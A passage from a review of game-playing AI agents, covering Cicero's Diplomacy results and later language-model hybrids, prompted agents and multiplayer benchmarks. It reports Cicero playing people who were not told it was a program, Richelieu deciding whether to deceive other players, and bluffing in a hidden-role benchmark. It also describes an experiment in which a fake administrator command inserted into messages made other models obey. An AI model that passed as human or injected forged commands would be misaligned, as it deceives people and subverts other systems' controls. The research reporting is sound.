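With 35 actions for each of seven players, there are more than 60 billion combinations, too many to compute for every position. The team therefore used an approximation that samples actions independently, reweights them to restore the correlations, and moves the policy network slightly towards the result. As with Diplodocus, the anchor stays fixed throughout training.

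Cicero's value function expects allies to coordinate, and it was an advantage only when they did. Brown and colleagues compared it with a value function trained by the Diplodocus method. Against six imitation agents that coordinated their orders, an agent using Cicero's value function scored 55%, while one using the Diplodocus value function scored 47%. Against a mixed group of search agents that chose their orders independently, the scores were 22% with Cicero's value function and 26% with the Diplodocus one.

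### Testing the parts

To test whether intents improved the messages, two experts rated the language model's unfiltered messages in 126 situations. They didn't know which version had written each message, but they were members of the team and had chosen the situations because they were interesting.

| Information given to the language model | Fits the board | Fits the plan | Notably high quality |
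|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conversation only | 61.9% | 76.2% | 20.6% |
| Conversation and board | 84.1% | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87.3% | 92.9% | 37.3% |

Adding the board improved the messages' fit with the position the most. Intents had the largest effect on whether messages fitted the plan, raising the number that did from 105 to 117. They also increased the number that fitted the position, but only by four, which could easily be chance.

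Good messages don't necessarily win games. Jonathan Gratch, who studies negotiation agents, questioned how much of Cicero's success came from its dialogue and how much from its planning, according to USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022). The team tried to measure this in simulated games, with one version of Cicero against six imitation agents:

| Version of Cicero | Score |
|---|---:|
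| Standard | 32.0% |
| Without intents or filters | 35.5% |
| Without nonsense filters | 35.8% |
| Without sending messages | 13.7% |
| Sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% |
| With a value function trained only on human games | 25.8% |

The standard errors are between one and two points. Agents that sent no messages did very badly, and sending more messages helped a lot. Removing the intents and filters did no harm, even though the experts had found that intents improved the messages. The imitation agents had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages tend to be allies, so they cooperated with whoever wrote to them most. This is the same error as when the imitation policy treated Russia's false thanks as sincere. These games therefore can't show whether better messages help.

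A version of Cicero that sent no messages and ignored any it received scored 10.5% in games against six standard copies, below an even share of 14.3%. Dialogue seems useful between agents that also plan, though these agents had all learned to talk in the same way.

The games with people provide some more direct evidence. Brown and colleagues counted how often an order to support another power's move matched a move that took place. Cicero's final orders produced 2.6 such matches per game, including support it received. The orders it would have given before any discussion that turn would have produced 2.1, and those of Diplodocus-High 1.6. The human players averaged 3.5. Talking improved Cicero's coordination, but it still fell well short of people. The comparison doesn't show how many points the improvement was worth, because nobody played out the games with the alternative orders.

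Games between people and a silent Cicero, or one without intents, would answer this directly, but the team didn't run any. MetaAI_Official explained that they expected such agents to frustrate people, who would refuse to cooperate and soon realise that they were playing a program. That prediction is reasonable, but without those games it is uncertain how much each part contributed to Cicero's results with people.

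### The 2022 league

Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Each game had one copy of Cicero and six people. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and no game continued past the game year 1908. The league divided the points in each game using sum-of-squares scoring.

Cicero's average score was 25.8%, and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. Meta described Cicero's score as more than double the human average. The two figures aren't independent, because the six opponents in each game share whatever Cicero doesn't win, and 74.2% divided by six is 12.4%. Cicero scored 1.8 times an even share, which would be 14.3%.

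Among participants who played more than one game, Cicero ranked in the top 10%. The full results give a better idea of what that means:

| Participants | Number, including Cicero | Cicero's rank |
|---|---:|---:|
| Everyone | 83 | 10th |
| At least two games | 46 | 4th |
| At least five games | 19 | 2nd |

Six of the nine people who finished above Cicero played only one game with it, so luck could explain their ranking. The strongest result by a person was 35.1% over 11 games.

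The team's paper gives no margin of error for Cicero's average. In the Diplodocus tournament, a score over 50 games had a standard error of about 4 points. If scores varied about as much in the league, the standard error for Cicero's 40 games would be about 4.5 points. That would put Cicero's average about two and a half standard errors above an even share, so Cicero was very probably stronger than the typical opponent. The leading person played 11 games, which is too few to show whether that person or Cicero was better.

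Cicero also came first in an eight-game tournament within the league. This is weaker evidence, because the organisers ranked players by the average of their best three games out of a maximum of six, which favours those who play more games. Only six of the 21 participants played at least five.

It is also unclear how strong the opposition was. MetaAI_Official said that the league included both new players and experienced ones who had done well in other tournaments. Specialist-Regret241, a Reddit user who claimed to have beaten Cicero twice and lost to it once, saw a wide range of skill but thought that none of the players were among the very best. The user then added that they had forgotten some of the participants. The league is evidence that Cicero could compete with good players in this format, but not that it had surpassed the best.

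Short turns suited Cicero. A human player had to divide five minutes between six conversations, while Cicero could hold all six at once. The blog post *On the Diplomacy AI* argues that this was a major advantage, because online players tend to trust people who write to them in detail. Short messages are also easier to imitate, and opponents had little time to question an inconsistency. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped Cicero's mistakes go unnoticed.

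The team first aimed for games with 24-hour turns, but switched to shorter turns because a game with 24-hour turns can last for months and they couldn't have collected enough of them. Shorter turns made a statistical test possible, but longer turns would have brought longer messages and more detailed plans. According to the blog post, Cicero would do poorly at a world championship with full-length turns, but the league results can't confirm or refute this prediction.

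The same post calls Cicero's tactics mediocre, based on one sample game. A reader objected that the team's earlier agents had played extremely well without messages, and the results of DORA and Diplodocus support that objection. Cicero's planning may well have been its greatest strength, which would make Gratch's question about its dialogue more important.

Players couldn't see one another's usernames, and nobody told them a program was playing. The website did state that it took part in AI research. The team wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and they worried that people would treat a known program differently. Players in their earlier no-press experiments had tried to find the agent and attack it. Nobody voiced suspicion during the league games, although one player did afterwards. The team told everyone at the end and asked for permission to publish their conversations.

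As in the Diplodocus tournament, anonymity made the test of playing strength fairer but prevented reputation from affecting play. The league also didn't test how people would negotiate with an agent they knew was an AI, though *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) later found that Cicero still won most games when players knew that a bot was present.

### What Cicero's planning leaves out

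Cicero uses conversation to influence orders in the current turn. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't model how its messages will affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Suppose Cicero has promised not to enter Burgundy, but entering would gain it a centre. Its value function takes the board and recent orders as input, so it may reflect the usual consequences of attacking a neighbour. But the dialogue isn't an input, so an attack after a promise has the same value as an attack without one. The anchor policy does take the dialogue as input, and the promise makes the attack less likely, but only because people in that situation attack less often. Cicero doesn't calculate how the lost trust would affect its later play.

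Cicero's memory is also limited. The models that process dialogue typically receive only the last few turns of it, so a promise from early in the game may no longer affect Cicero's plans or messages.

Intents are also a narrow form of control. They specify only orders, so the planner can't use them to make the language model ask a question, explain a decision or reveal a secret at a useful moment. Cicero sometimes does these things because people do, but it doesn't plan them. The team considered intents that would cover the tone of a message or the actions of third parties, but decided against them. Richer intents are harder to infer from human messages, harder for the planner to choose, and more likely to be unlike anything the language model saw in training.

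Cicero depends on a large archive of conversations between people playing Diplomacy. Its training used nearly 13 million of their messages, and its language model, intent labels and anchor policy all come from that archive. The general method could be useful elsewhere, but these components would need new data for any other game.

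## Hybrids that use a general language model in place of human game records

Few games have an archive of human play like the one Cicero learned from. For other games, developers may be able to use a pretrained language model in place of the policy that earlier hybrids trained on game records. The model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it may predict fairly well what people expect from a partner.

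Researchers have tried several ways of using a general language model in place of human game records. Most studies measured whether the agent wins more, and they rarely measured whether people can play well with it.

### InstructRL: describing a convention in words

*Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (Hu and Sadigh, 2023) starts from the problem that a game can have several equally good conventions. In its toy game, Alice can see which of five balls are worth +1 point and which are worth −1, but Bob can't. Alice says a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either picks up a ball or ends the game. After Bob takes a ball's points, the ball goes back on the table and is now worth −1. A person would expect Bob to take the ball Alice names and to stop when she repeats a number. Ordinary self-play often learns an arbitrary code instead, which scores just as well.

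Their method, InstructRL, lets a person state the convention in a sentence, such as "I should select the same number as my partner". A simple program describes the agent's observation and its possible actions in English. The language model then estimates how well each action fits the instruction, and these estimates become a policy, $p_{\mathrm{LLM}}$. Reinforcement learning uses this as the anchor policy and maximises

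$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[R - \lambda \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h_t)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(\cdot \mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

where *R* is the total score and *h*ₜ is what the player has seen by turn *t*. This is piKL's penalty with a written instruction in place of human games. A second version uses Q-learning, which estimates the expected score *Q*(*a*) of each action, and picks the action with the highest *Q*(*a*) + λ log $p_{\mathrm{LLM}}$(*a*). In the toy game, this version found the natural convention in all ten training runs.

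For Hanabi, Hu and Sadigh wrote two instructions. One told the agent to play the cards its partner had hinted at by colour, and the other to play those hinted at by number. GPT-3.5 answered yes or no to whether each action fitted the instruction. In the Q-learning version, a "yes" raised log $p_{\mathrm{LLM}}$ by 1 compared with a "no", so λ is the number of points by which the instruction favours an action. λ began at 0.15 and fell below 0.01 during training. A bonus that small won't make an agent accept a much worse move, but it can determine which of two conventions with similar scores the agent learns. The trained agents averaged 23.8 and 23.9 points when playing with copies of themselves, compared with 24.0 for ordinary Q-learning.

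Ten people then played one game in each of three conditions:

| Partner | Average score | Games lost by using up all lives |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary Q-learning agent | 9.8 ± 3.4 | 5 of 10 |
| InstructRL agent, instruction hidden | 7.8 ± 3.2 | 6 of 10 |
| InstructRL agent, instruction shown | 18.7 ± 2.2 | 1 of 10 |

The margins are one standard error. Even with only ten people, the benefit of seeing the instruction is fairly clear. But the instructed agents were no easier to play with than the ordinary one until people knew the convention. Hu and Sadigh didn't test the ordinary agent with a written description of its habits, so it is unclear how much of the gain required special training. A description might have helped less with the ordinary agent, because it mixes colour and number hints.

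How much human knowledge the language model supplied is also debatable. GPT-3.5 saw only the partner's last action, not the rules of Hanabi or the cards. For each instruction, its answers to 3,852 questions exactly matched those of a simple hand-written rule. The conventions came from Hu and Sadigh, who knew how experienced players give hints. The language model translated these conventions into a form that reinforcement learning could use, which would be more valuable in games where the rule is hard to write by hand. The translation doesn't have to be perfect, since training still produced nearly identical agents when a shorter instruction led to errors in about 3% of the answers.

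The agent needs to train with the instruction. When Hu and Sadigh added the anchor to an ordinary agent after training, its score when paired with the agent that used number hints rose only from 21.1 to 21.3. With this method, then, a person can't just tell a finished agent which convention to use.

### DipLLM: training a language model to write orders

*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model itself as the player, whereas InstructRL uses it to guide a separate agent. The DipLLM team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, for no-press Diplomacy.

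DipLLM writes orders for one unit at a time. Its prompt contains the board, the previous turn's orders, the orders it has already chosen this turn and a list of candidate orders for the next unit. With five units, it makes five choices from about 26 orders each, instead of one choice from 12 million combinations. The probability of a complete set of orders is the product of the separate choices:

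$$\pi(a^1,\dots,a^D \mid s) = \prod_{d=1}^{D} \pi(a^d \mid s, a^1,\dots,a^{d-1})$$

Here *s* is the position, *D* is the number of units and *a*ᵈ is the order for unit *d*. Fine-tuning aims at a joint policy modelled on piKL's:

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \exp\big(Q(a) + \beta \log \tau(a)\big)$$

*Q*(*a*) is the expected score of the complete set of orders *a*, τ is a human-like anchor policy, and β is the weight on the anchor. In piKL, the anchor strength λ also divides the whole exponent, so β and λ aren't on the same scale.

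To train on single orders, Xu and colleagues need a value for each one that takes the remaining units into account. They use

$$Q^d = \log \sum_{a^{d+1},\dots,a^D} \exp\big(Q(a) + \beta \log \tau(a)\big)$$

where the sum covers everything the later units could do. Suppose France has armies in Paris and Marseilles, and call the exponential for each pair of orders its weight. An attack on Burgundy from Paris has weight 6 with support from Marseilles and weight 1 without it. The pairs in which Paris holds have a total weight of 3. The target policy therefore chooses the supported attack 60% of the time. Going unit by unit, Paris attacks with probability 7/10, and Marseilles then supports it with probability 6/7, which again gives 60%. Xu and colleagues prove that the two policies are always equivalent. In practice the sum has too many terms to compute, so they replace it with a lower bound based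 on one complete set of orders.

The training data still depends on human game records. DipNet, which Paquette and colleagues trained to imitate human players, plays the training games. piKL then searches the positions from those games with DipNet as its anchor, and Llama learns from the results.

According to Xu and colleagues, DipLLM used only 1.5% of the data that Cicero required. They estimated Cicero's data from its GPU usage because Meta's paper gave no exact number. The percentage covers only fine-tuning, so it leaves out the human games used to train DipNet and the text used to pretrain Llama. It is better evidence of more efficient training than of independence from human records.

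The claim that DipLLM beats Cicero also needs qualification. In a pool of five agents, DipLLM scored 23.0% and Cicero 20.8%, and no other agent scored above 6.6%. These were no-press games in which every agent played without search, so Cicero could neither send messages nor plan. In a separate test, also without messages, one DipLLM played against six copies of Cicero that used search, and won more than one game in seven.

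Xu and colleagues also added a light search to DipLLM, which raised its score from 16.7% to 20.2%. They name the opponent as DipNet in one place and Cicero in another. Cicero is more likely, because DipLLM without search scored 29.4% against six DipNets.

No-press games also put Cicero at a disadvantage, because its value function rates positions as if allies will coordinate by talking. Diplodocus, which Meta designed for the no-press game, would have been a tougher opponent, but Xu and colleagues didn't include it.

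Their other tests give some idea of what pretraining contributed. Against six DipNets, Llama without fine-tuning scored 0.2% when it wrote all its orders at once and 9.9% when it wrote them one unit at a time. Its general knowledge was not enough to match a policy trained on human games. But when Xu and colleagues fine-tuned DipLLM and DipNet on the same 100 games, DipLLM overtook DipNet, and with 500 games it led by 6.7 points. Pretraining may explain why DipLLM learned quickly, though it is also more than 20 times as large as DipNet and used a different training objective.

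All of these opponents were programs. Xu and colleagues compared DipLLM's opening moves with those that piKL recommends, but they did not report how often DipLLM predicts people's orders. Its anchor may well keep its play fairly human-like, but their results don't establish this.

### Richelieu: storing self-play as memory

Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Richelieu*, leave the language model's weights unchanged and store the agent's experience as text. Richelieu plays full-press Diplomacy by sending a general model, such as GPT-4, a series of prompts each turn:

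1. It judges which powers are allies or enemies and what each one intends.
2. It proposes a sub-goal, such as containing a distant power that is growing too strong.
3. It retrieves past turns with similar positions and sub-goals, and revises its plan in light of how they turned out.
4. It negotiates, checking whether other players' messages fit their apparent aims and whether it needs to deceive anyone.
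5. It chooses its orders and adds the turn to its memory.

In self-play, copies of Richelieu control all seven powers. The memory stores positions, sub-goals, messages and orders, along with an evaluation of each sub-goal, which the agent updates as the game develops. In later games, these evaluations encourage the agent to choose sub-goals similar to those rated well and to change those rated badly. Unlike InstructRL and DipLLM, Richelieu has no mathematical objective that training maximises. Its improvement levels off. Guan and colleagues suggest that as the memory grows, the retrieved turns may become almost identical and so provide less useful information.

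They tested Richelieu against Cicero in games with messages, which makes this a more complete comparison than DipLLM's:

| Players | Richelieu's wins per seat | Cicero's wins per seat |
|---|---:|---:|
| Four Richelieus, three Ciceros | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| Three Richelieus, four Ciceros | 6.7% | 6.1% |

The differences are small, and the paper's table has no margins of error. Guan and colleagues typically ran 1,000 games per test. If they did so here, each difference would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so neither would be convincing alone. Richelieu also finished with the most centres in drawn games slightly more often. The results make it plausible that Richelieu is as good as Cicero, but they only weakly support the claim that it is better.

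Adding the parts one at a time gives clearer results. In games of three Richelieus against four Ciceros, the version of Richelieu using plain GPT-4 won 0.4% of the time. Adding judgments of the other players raised this to 0.7%, sub-goals to 3.3%, the negotiation steps to 3.8%, reflection on past turns to 5.2%, and experience from self-play to 6.7%. Sub-goals added 2.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 from self-play.

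The results also depended on the language model. Self-play raised the GPT-4 version from 1.5 points below Cicero to 0.7 above it, and the Llama 3 version from 2.3 points below to about level. The versions built on Spark Desk and ERNIE Bot improved but still scored below Cicero.

Beating Cicero is at least some evidence that Richelieu can negotiate with players other than copies of itself, because Cicero learned its language from people. Guan and colleagues report that the GPT-4 version identified relationships correctly 86% of the time and intentions 75%, but every player in that test was a Richelieu, four using GPT-4 and three using Llama 3. A program that reasons through the same steps as Richelieu is probably easier for it to predict than a person who is angry about a broken promise.

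### Game solvers that choose what to say

Cicero's planner chooses orders but can't choose the tone of a message. *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* (Gemp, Patel and colleagues, 2024) treats such choices as moves in a game. A player's move is an instruction from a short list, such as to sound assertive or submissive. A language model writes the message, and after a few exchanges another language model estimates how much each player has gained, which serves as that player's final score.

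The solver, counterfactual regret minimisation, computes an approximate equilibrium over the instructions by applying a form of DORA's regret matching at each point in the conversation. During a conversation, the language model receives the solver's chosen instruction as part of its prompt.

Gemp and colleagues tried this on three tasks. In one, players agree on a day to meet, and the instruction is which day to propose. In another they trade fruit, and the instruction sets the tone. In the third they debate a topic, and the instruction is to appeal to logic, credibility or emotion. The table shows averages over 200 generated games per task:

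| Task | Gain from adopting the solver's instructions | Gain from abandoning them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Meetings | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Fruit | 0.038 | 0.009 |

The first column is what a player gains by being the first to use the solver. The second is how much players could gain by leaving the solver's strategy when both follow it. These values are low, so the strategy is close to an equilibrium of the modelled game.

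Another solver expands the list of instructions by repeatedly sampling new ones, testing them against the current equilibrium and adding the best one. In the fruit task, the list started with "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and no particular tone, and the solver then added "angry", "relaxed" and "enthusiastic".

Solving a game for every conversation takes a lot of computation, so Gemp and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the solver's choices in new games. They calculated that players should choose this network over a language model without instructions about 76% of the time when trading fruit but only 44% of the time when scheduling meetings, so the network helped only with trading fruit.

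Here the language model replaces human data about both how people reply and what they gain, and it could be wrong about either. Gemp and colleagues found "submissive" to be the most common tone in the first equilibrium for fruit trading, and they suggest it may exploit another language model's tendency to be fair. A human trader might instead take advantage of a submissive partner. The equilibrium also depends on the language model following its instructions. In the debate task, a separate model recognised the intended style of argument in 75 of 100 messages.

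### Training language models by self-play

Self-play can also update a language model's weights. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to play both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move, and training made the reasoning and moves that led to wins more likely.

The two sides of a game may have different chances of winning, so SPIRAL keeps a running average result *b* for each side of each game. After a result *R*, the update is

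$$b \leftarrow 0.95\,b + 0.05\,R, \qquad A = R - b$$

and *A* determines how strongly the model learns from the game. If the first player in noughts and crosses averages 0.4, a win worth 1 counts as about 0.6 and a loss worth −1 as about −1.4. Without separate averages, the model stopped writing out its reasoning, and its accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%.

An obvious safeguard against this kind of drift is to use InstructRL's objective with the original language model as the anchor. In SPIRAL, however, Liu and colleagues set the weight on the KL penalty to zero. They limit how much the model can change in one update, but many small changes can still take it far from where it began. Their separate averages prevented the collapse in reasoning, but they did not test whether a KL penalty would also have prevented it.

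SPIRAL trains language models through self-play, mainly to improve their reasoning. It raised one 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%, and the model's average win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash in six games from 18.7% to 59.5%. But an instruction-tuned model already averaged 57.6% in those games without this training. In the negotiation game, the instruction-tuned model won 46.2% of the time and the self-play model won 33.2%.

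*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to cooperation by adding a small version of Hanabi. It calculates the value of each move from the rewards that follow, and compares that value with the average for the same player position. Its training objective has no penalty for diverging from the original model either. A model trained on three simple games improved by 28.7% on a harder poker game and by 22.9% on a larger version of Hanabi, neither of which it had trained on.

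In the competitive games, Yuan and colleagues tested their models against search programs or equilibrium policies, which is a reasonable test of strength. In Hanabi, they measured how well each model played with itself. Self-play scores are a poor guide to how well a model cooperates with anyone else, as the cross-play results for ordinary self-play agents showed. Starting from a language model might lead to more familiar conventions, but these scores can't show whether it does.

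*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) describes self-play with a reference model. The method keeps a copy of the starting model and penalizes KL divergence from it during training. But it trains a model on instructions that the model generates for itself, not on a strategy game, so it doesn't show whether the penalty would preserve human conventions in a game such as Hanabi or Diplomacy.

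### Whether the conventions suit people

Even a penalty that works perfectly only keeps a model close to its original version, whose habits may not be human. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which people exchanged descriptions with another person or with GPT-5. In one condition, the prompt told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions short and shorten them further as the game went on. Turns were shorter and slightly more accurate than with GPT-5's default behaviour. The messages were about as short as those between two people, and 59% of participants thought this version was human, compared with 12% for the default. Participants still rated human partners higher on every question in the exit survey.

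Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, propose a way to measure part of what win rates don't capture. For each card played in Hanabi, they calculate the chance that it would fail given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. They then subtract the actual failure rate. If the calculated chance is 40% but only 15% of the cards fail, the gap is 25 percentage points, which suggests that the partner's choice of hints conveyed information beyond their literal content.

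The gap was 26.2 points in games between people, most of whom probably knew the conventions published by their online community. With AI partners, it was 16.4 points for the cards people played, although two participants supplied more than half of those plays. When the partner was an agent that just gave informative hints, 34.4% of people's cards failed. The rate fell to 14.4% with the best of the agents that chose hints by predicting what the person would do next, even though the literal risk was similar.

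Pairs of rule-based programs had a gap of −0.6 points, mostly because they played cards they knew to be safe. The gap reached 21.7 points for off-belief agents trained to read more into their partners' actions. A large gap between programs could therefore come from conventions that people don't know, so Fukushima and colleagues recommend measuring it in games with human partners. Of the language-model hybrids described here, only InstructRL has reported results from such games, which involved ten people.

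## The case for prompting a language model alone

Nearly every agent described so far was trained for the game it played. The simplest way to use a language model is to skip that training. A program describes the position in text, and a general model replies with its messages and moves, without any change to its weights or an added search algorithm.

The best argument for this approach is that a general language model's training text probably covers situations that are rare in the games other methods learn from. An imitation policy learns from the games in one archive, and self-play learns from games among copies of one agent. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including strategy guides, histories of wartime alliances and quarrels over broken promises. If a losing Austria threatens to hand its centres to Russia unless Italy helps, for example, that text probably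 describes many such threats.

The model can also reason during play. A policy network evaluates any position in a single calculation, however unfamiliar, while a language model can write out several steps before it answers. In response to Austria's threat, it might check whether Austria can still hand over its centres and whether Russia would turn on Italy next. This resembles search, but the model may not consider the right replies or judge them correctly.

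The developer of a prompted agent can also improve it by switching to a better model when one is released, without training anything. Diplodocus, by contrast, is as strong today as when its training ended. People can change how a prompted agent plays by rewriting its instructions, whereas adding an instruction to Hu and Sadigh's ordinary Hanabi agent after training made almost no difference.

No theorem like those for piKL supports any of this, so the case depends on experiments.

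### Putting Diplomacy into text

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI in 2026) describes a harness for full-press Diplomacy. A harness is the software that describes a game to a model, collects its answers and passes them to the game. Earlier prompted agents needed the largest models or extra training. With this harness, an untuned model with 24 billion parameters, small enough to run on consumer hardware, can reliably finish a game.

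The harness helps the model largely through its description of the board, which lists every unit and supply centre. For each of the player's own units, the description also gives the neighbouring provinces, the nearest foreign units and the nearest centres to capture, with a route to each. The harness computes these routes separately for armies and fleets, so the model doesn't have to reconstruct the map from memory. The paper's example, for an Italian army in Venice, contains two mistakes. It lists Tyrolia as a supply centre, and it routes the army to Vienna through Tyrolia and then Bohemia, although Tyrolia borders Vienna. If the real prompts had similar errors, the harness would have caused some of the bad orders.

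A turn then goes as follows:

1. The models send private or public messages, all at the same time, for a set number of rounds.
2. Each model writes a summary for its private diary. It records what the players agreed, whether it intends to comply, and how it now regards each power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally.
3. The harness gives the model its legal orders, and the model reasons about them before writing one for each unit.
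4. If an answer is late, garbled or illegal, the harness asks again. If that fails too, the unit holds its position.

Cicero plans its moves first and then writes messages to suit them, whereas the model here talks first and uses its diary to carry its plan over to its orders. The list of legal orders leaves out support for other powers' units, so the model must work out for itself the support orders that alliances depend on.

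To compare models, Duffy and colleagues had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The games ended in 1925 at the latest. A model's score is the number of years it survived plus its final centre count, with a bonus for winning early. If the years count from 1900, as the scores imply, surviving to the end with six centres scores 31 points, and winning in 1920 with 18 centres scores 48.

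| Model playing France | Score |
|---|---:|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

Larger models generally did better, but the test can't distinguish between the top models. Finishing a game is also a modest standard, because models did so even though the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders.

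In a separate test without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, compared with 0.65 points when messages were allowed. Judging from the reported p-values, the two margins differ by less than one standard error, so the difference may be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations with other powers made it reluctant to attack them, which is also possible.

### Critical State Analysis and better prompts

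Complete games use many tokens and their results vary a lot, so Duffy and colleagues also developed Critical State Analysis. This method saves one position and replays a single phase from it 30 to 120 times, changing only the feature under study, such as a paragraph in the prompt. It uses about an eightieth of the tokens needed to play the same number of games to 1930.

Three changes to the prompt made more orders succeed when Devstral-Small played all seven powers. The first repeated the legal moves in a short list. The second explained support and gave 12 examples, though this mostly helped ordinary moves and had little effect on support orders. The third removed past orders from the prompt when the model chose new ones, because the old orders influenced it too much. Removing them could be a drawback in games with people, who also communicate through their orders. Order success is also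 a narrow measure, since it counts a bounce as a failure even when the bounce keeps an enemy out of Burgundy.

The team also wrote three increasingly aggressive sets of instructions because the models left too many units idle. The last set includes the line "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE. MOVES = VICTORY" and requires the model to name at least one centre it will capture. Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 58.9% to 24.1%. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine games out of ten with this prompt and three with the original. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 2% of the time.

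This is a big gain for a few paragraphs of text. But the text contains human knowledge about the game, and Duffy and colleagues spent months refining even their baseline prompts, so prompting a model still takes some game-specific work. The advice may also suit only weak opponents. For example, a player who believed that holding never wins would abandon a stalemate line.

Another experiment shows how misleading games among models can be. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy, then told the model playing Turkey to win over the other powers, which were played by Mistral-Small. Appeals to reason, empathy or fairness rarely worked. Inserting a fake command from an administrator, telling the recipient to obey Turkey, worked about as often as the best ordinary method and shifted attitudes more than twice as far. Few people would fall for this,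 so an agent could learn to persuade models very well without getting any better at persuading people.

### What changed between 2024 and late 2026

Plain prompting was very weak in 2024. Without Richelieu's additional steps, GPT-4 almost never beat Cicero. Duffy and colleagues also cite GameBench, a 2024 benchmark in which no model matched people and GPT-4 sometimes did worse than random play.

The best current evidence comes from Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, used it to rank 39 prompted models over 147,015 matches in ten games, including chess, heads-up no-limit poker, bargaining and a word game for teams. Each game has equal weight in the ranking. The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a model's expected score against another, counting a draw as half a win, is

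$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_1 - R_2)/400}}$$

where *R*₁ is the model's own rating and *R*₂ its opponent's. The last column below applies this formula with o3, which had the highest score in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy test, as the opponent.

| Model | Rating | Expected score against o3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 82% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 75% |
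| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 228 | 59% |
| o3 | 165 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 147 | 47% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78 | 38% |

GPT-5.5 led the first release of this ranking, which covered 23 models, and is now fifth. It was also far ahead of 48 other models in *Agent Island*, which had run 999 multiplayer games of cooperation, conflict and persuasion. Models have also improved quickly at single-player games. Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that leading models could barely win this card game a few months earlier, but now win more than 90% of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

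Newer models usually play better, but not always. GPT-6 Sol is rated 202, below the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 222, and Claude Opus 5.5 is rated 226, below the older Claude Opus 5 at 248. Both gaps are larger than the margins of error, so a developer who switches models should test the new one on the game it will play. Models with similar overall ratings can also differ widely on individual games. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same rating in the first release, but Opus 5 was better at most of the board games and Sol won their poker contest by 118 matches to 82.

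These ratings compare language models only with one another, so they don't show how a model would do against a chess engine, a specialised poker program or a person. Only 28 of the 39 models have poker results, which stop in early October 2026.

Prompting also moves much of the cost from training to play. A 100-hand poker match in Game Arena cost about $35 on average. After adjusting for differences between games, Plomecka and colleagues put the cost of Gemini 4 Carbon at about 28 cents per turn, nearly four times that of Gemini 4 Argon. These sums are trivial for one important negotiation but prohibitive for the millions of games a self-play agent might use in training.

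### Bluffing in Blood on the Clocktower

Hidden-role games such as Werewolf give a language model a better chance to use what it has learned about people, because they consist mostly of talking. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) tested models on Blood on the Clocktower, a complex relative of Werewolf. Evil players know who their teammates are, while good players know only their own role, which usually comes with a special power. Each day the players vote on whom to execute, and each night the leader of the evil team, the Demon, kills someone. The good team wins if it executes the Demon in time.

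Patel's Clocktower Bench ranks models from 386 games in which copies of one model play as the good team and copies of another as the evil team. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first, about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. With that lead, it would win about 92% of games between the two. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Astra was 580 points ahead of GPT-5.4, released in March. Blanco adds that OpenAI's models did better mainly as the good team, because they were more sceptical of isolated evidence. As the evil team, they and Anthropic's models were almost equal.

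The size of the improvement depends heavily on the game. Across Game Arena's ten games, the ratings imply that Astra would score only 72% against Opus 4.6.

In one game that Patel describes, Astra's Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who might be evil. An evil teammate whose power still worked after death offered to be accused. The Demon accused this teammate, and the good team executed them. A good player then used a power to check the dead player's role and confirmed that it was evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

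In the second game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team, and the good players were about to execute the Demon. One evil player would secretly become the new Demon if that happened. She joined the accusers and proposed a test in which they would next execute the player who claimed to be the Saint if the game continued after the first execution. This player really was the Saint, and the evil team wins at once if the good team executes the Saint. The Saint agreed, expecting the Demon's death to end the game.

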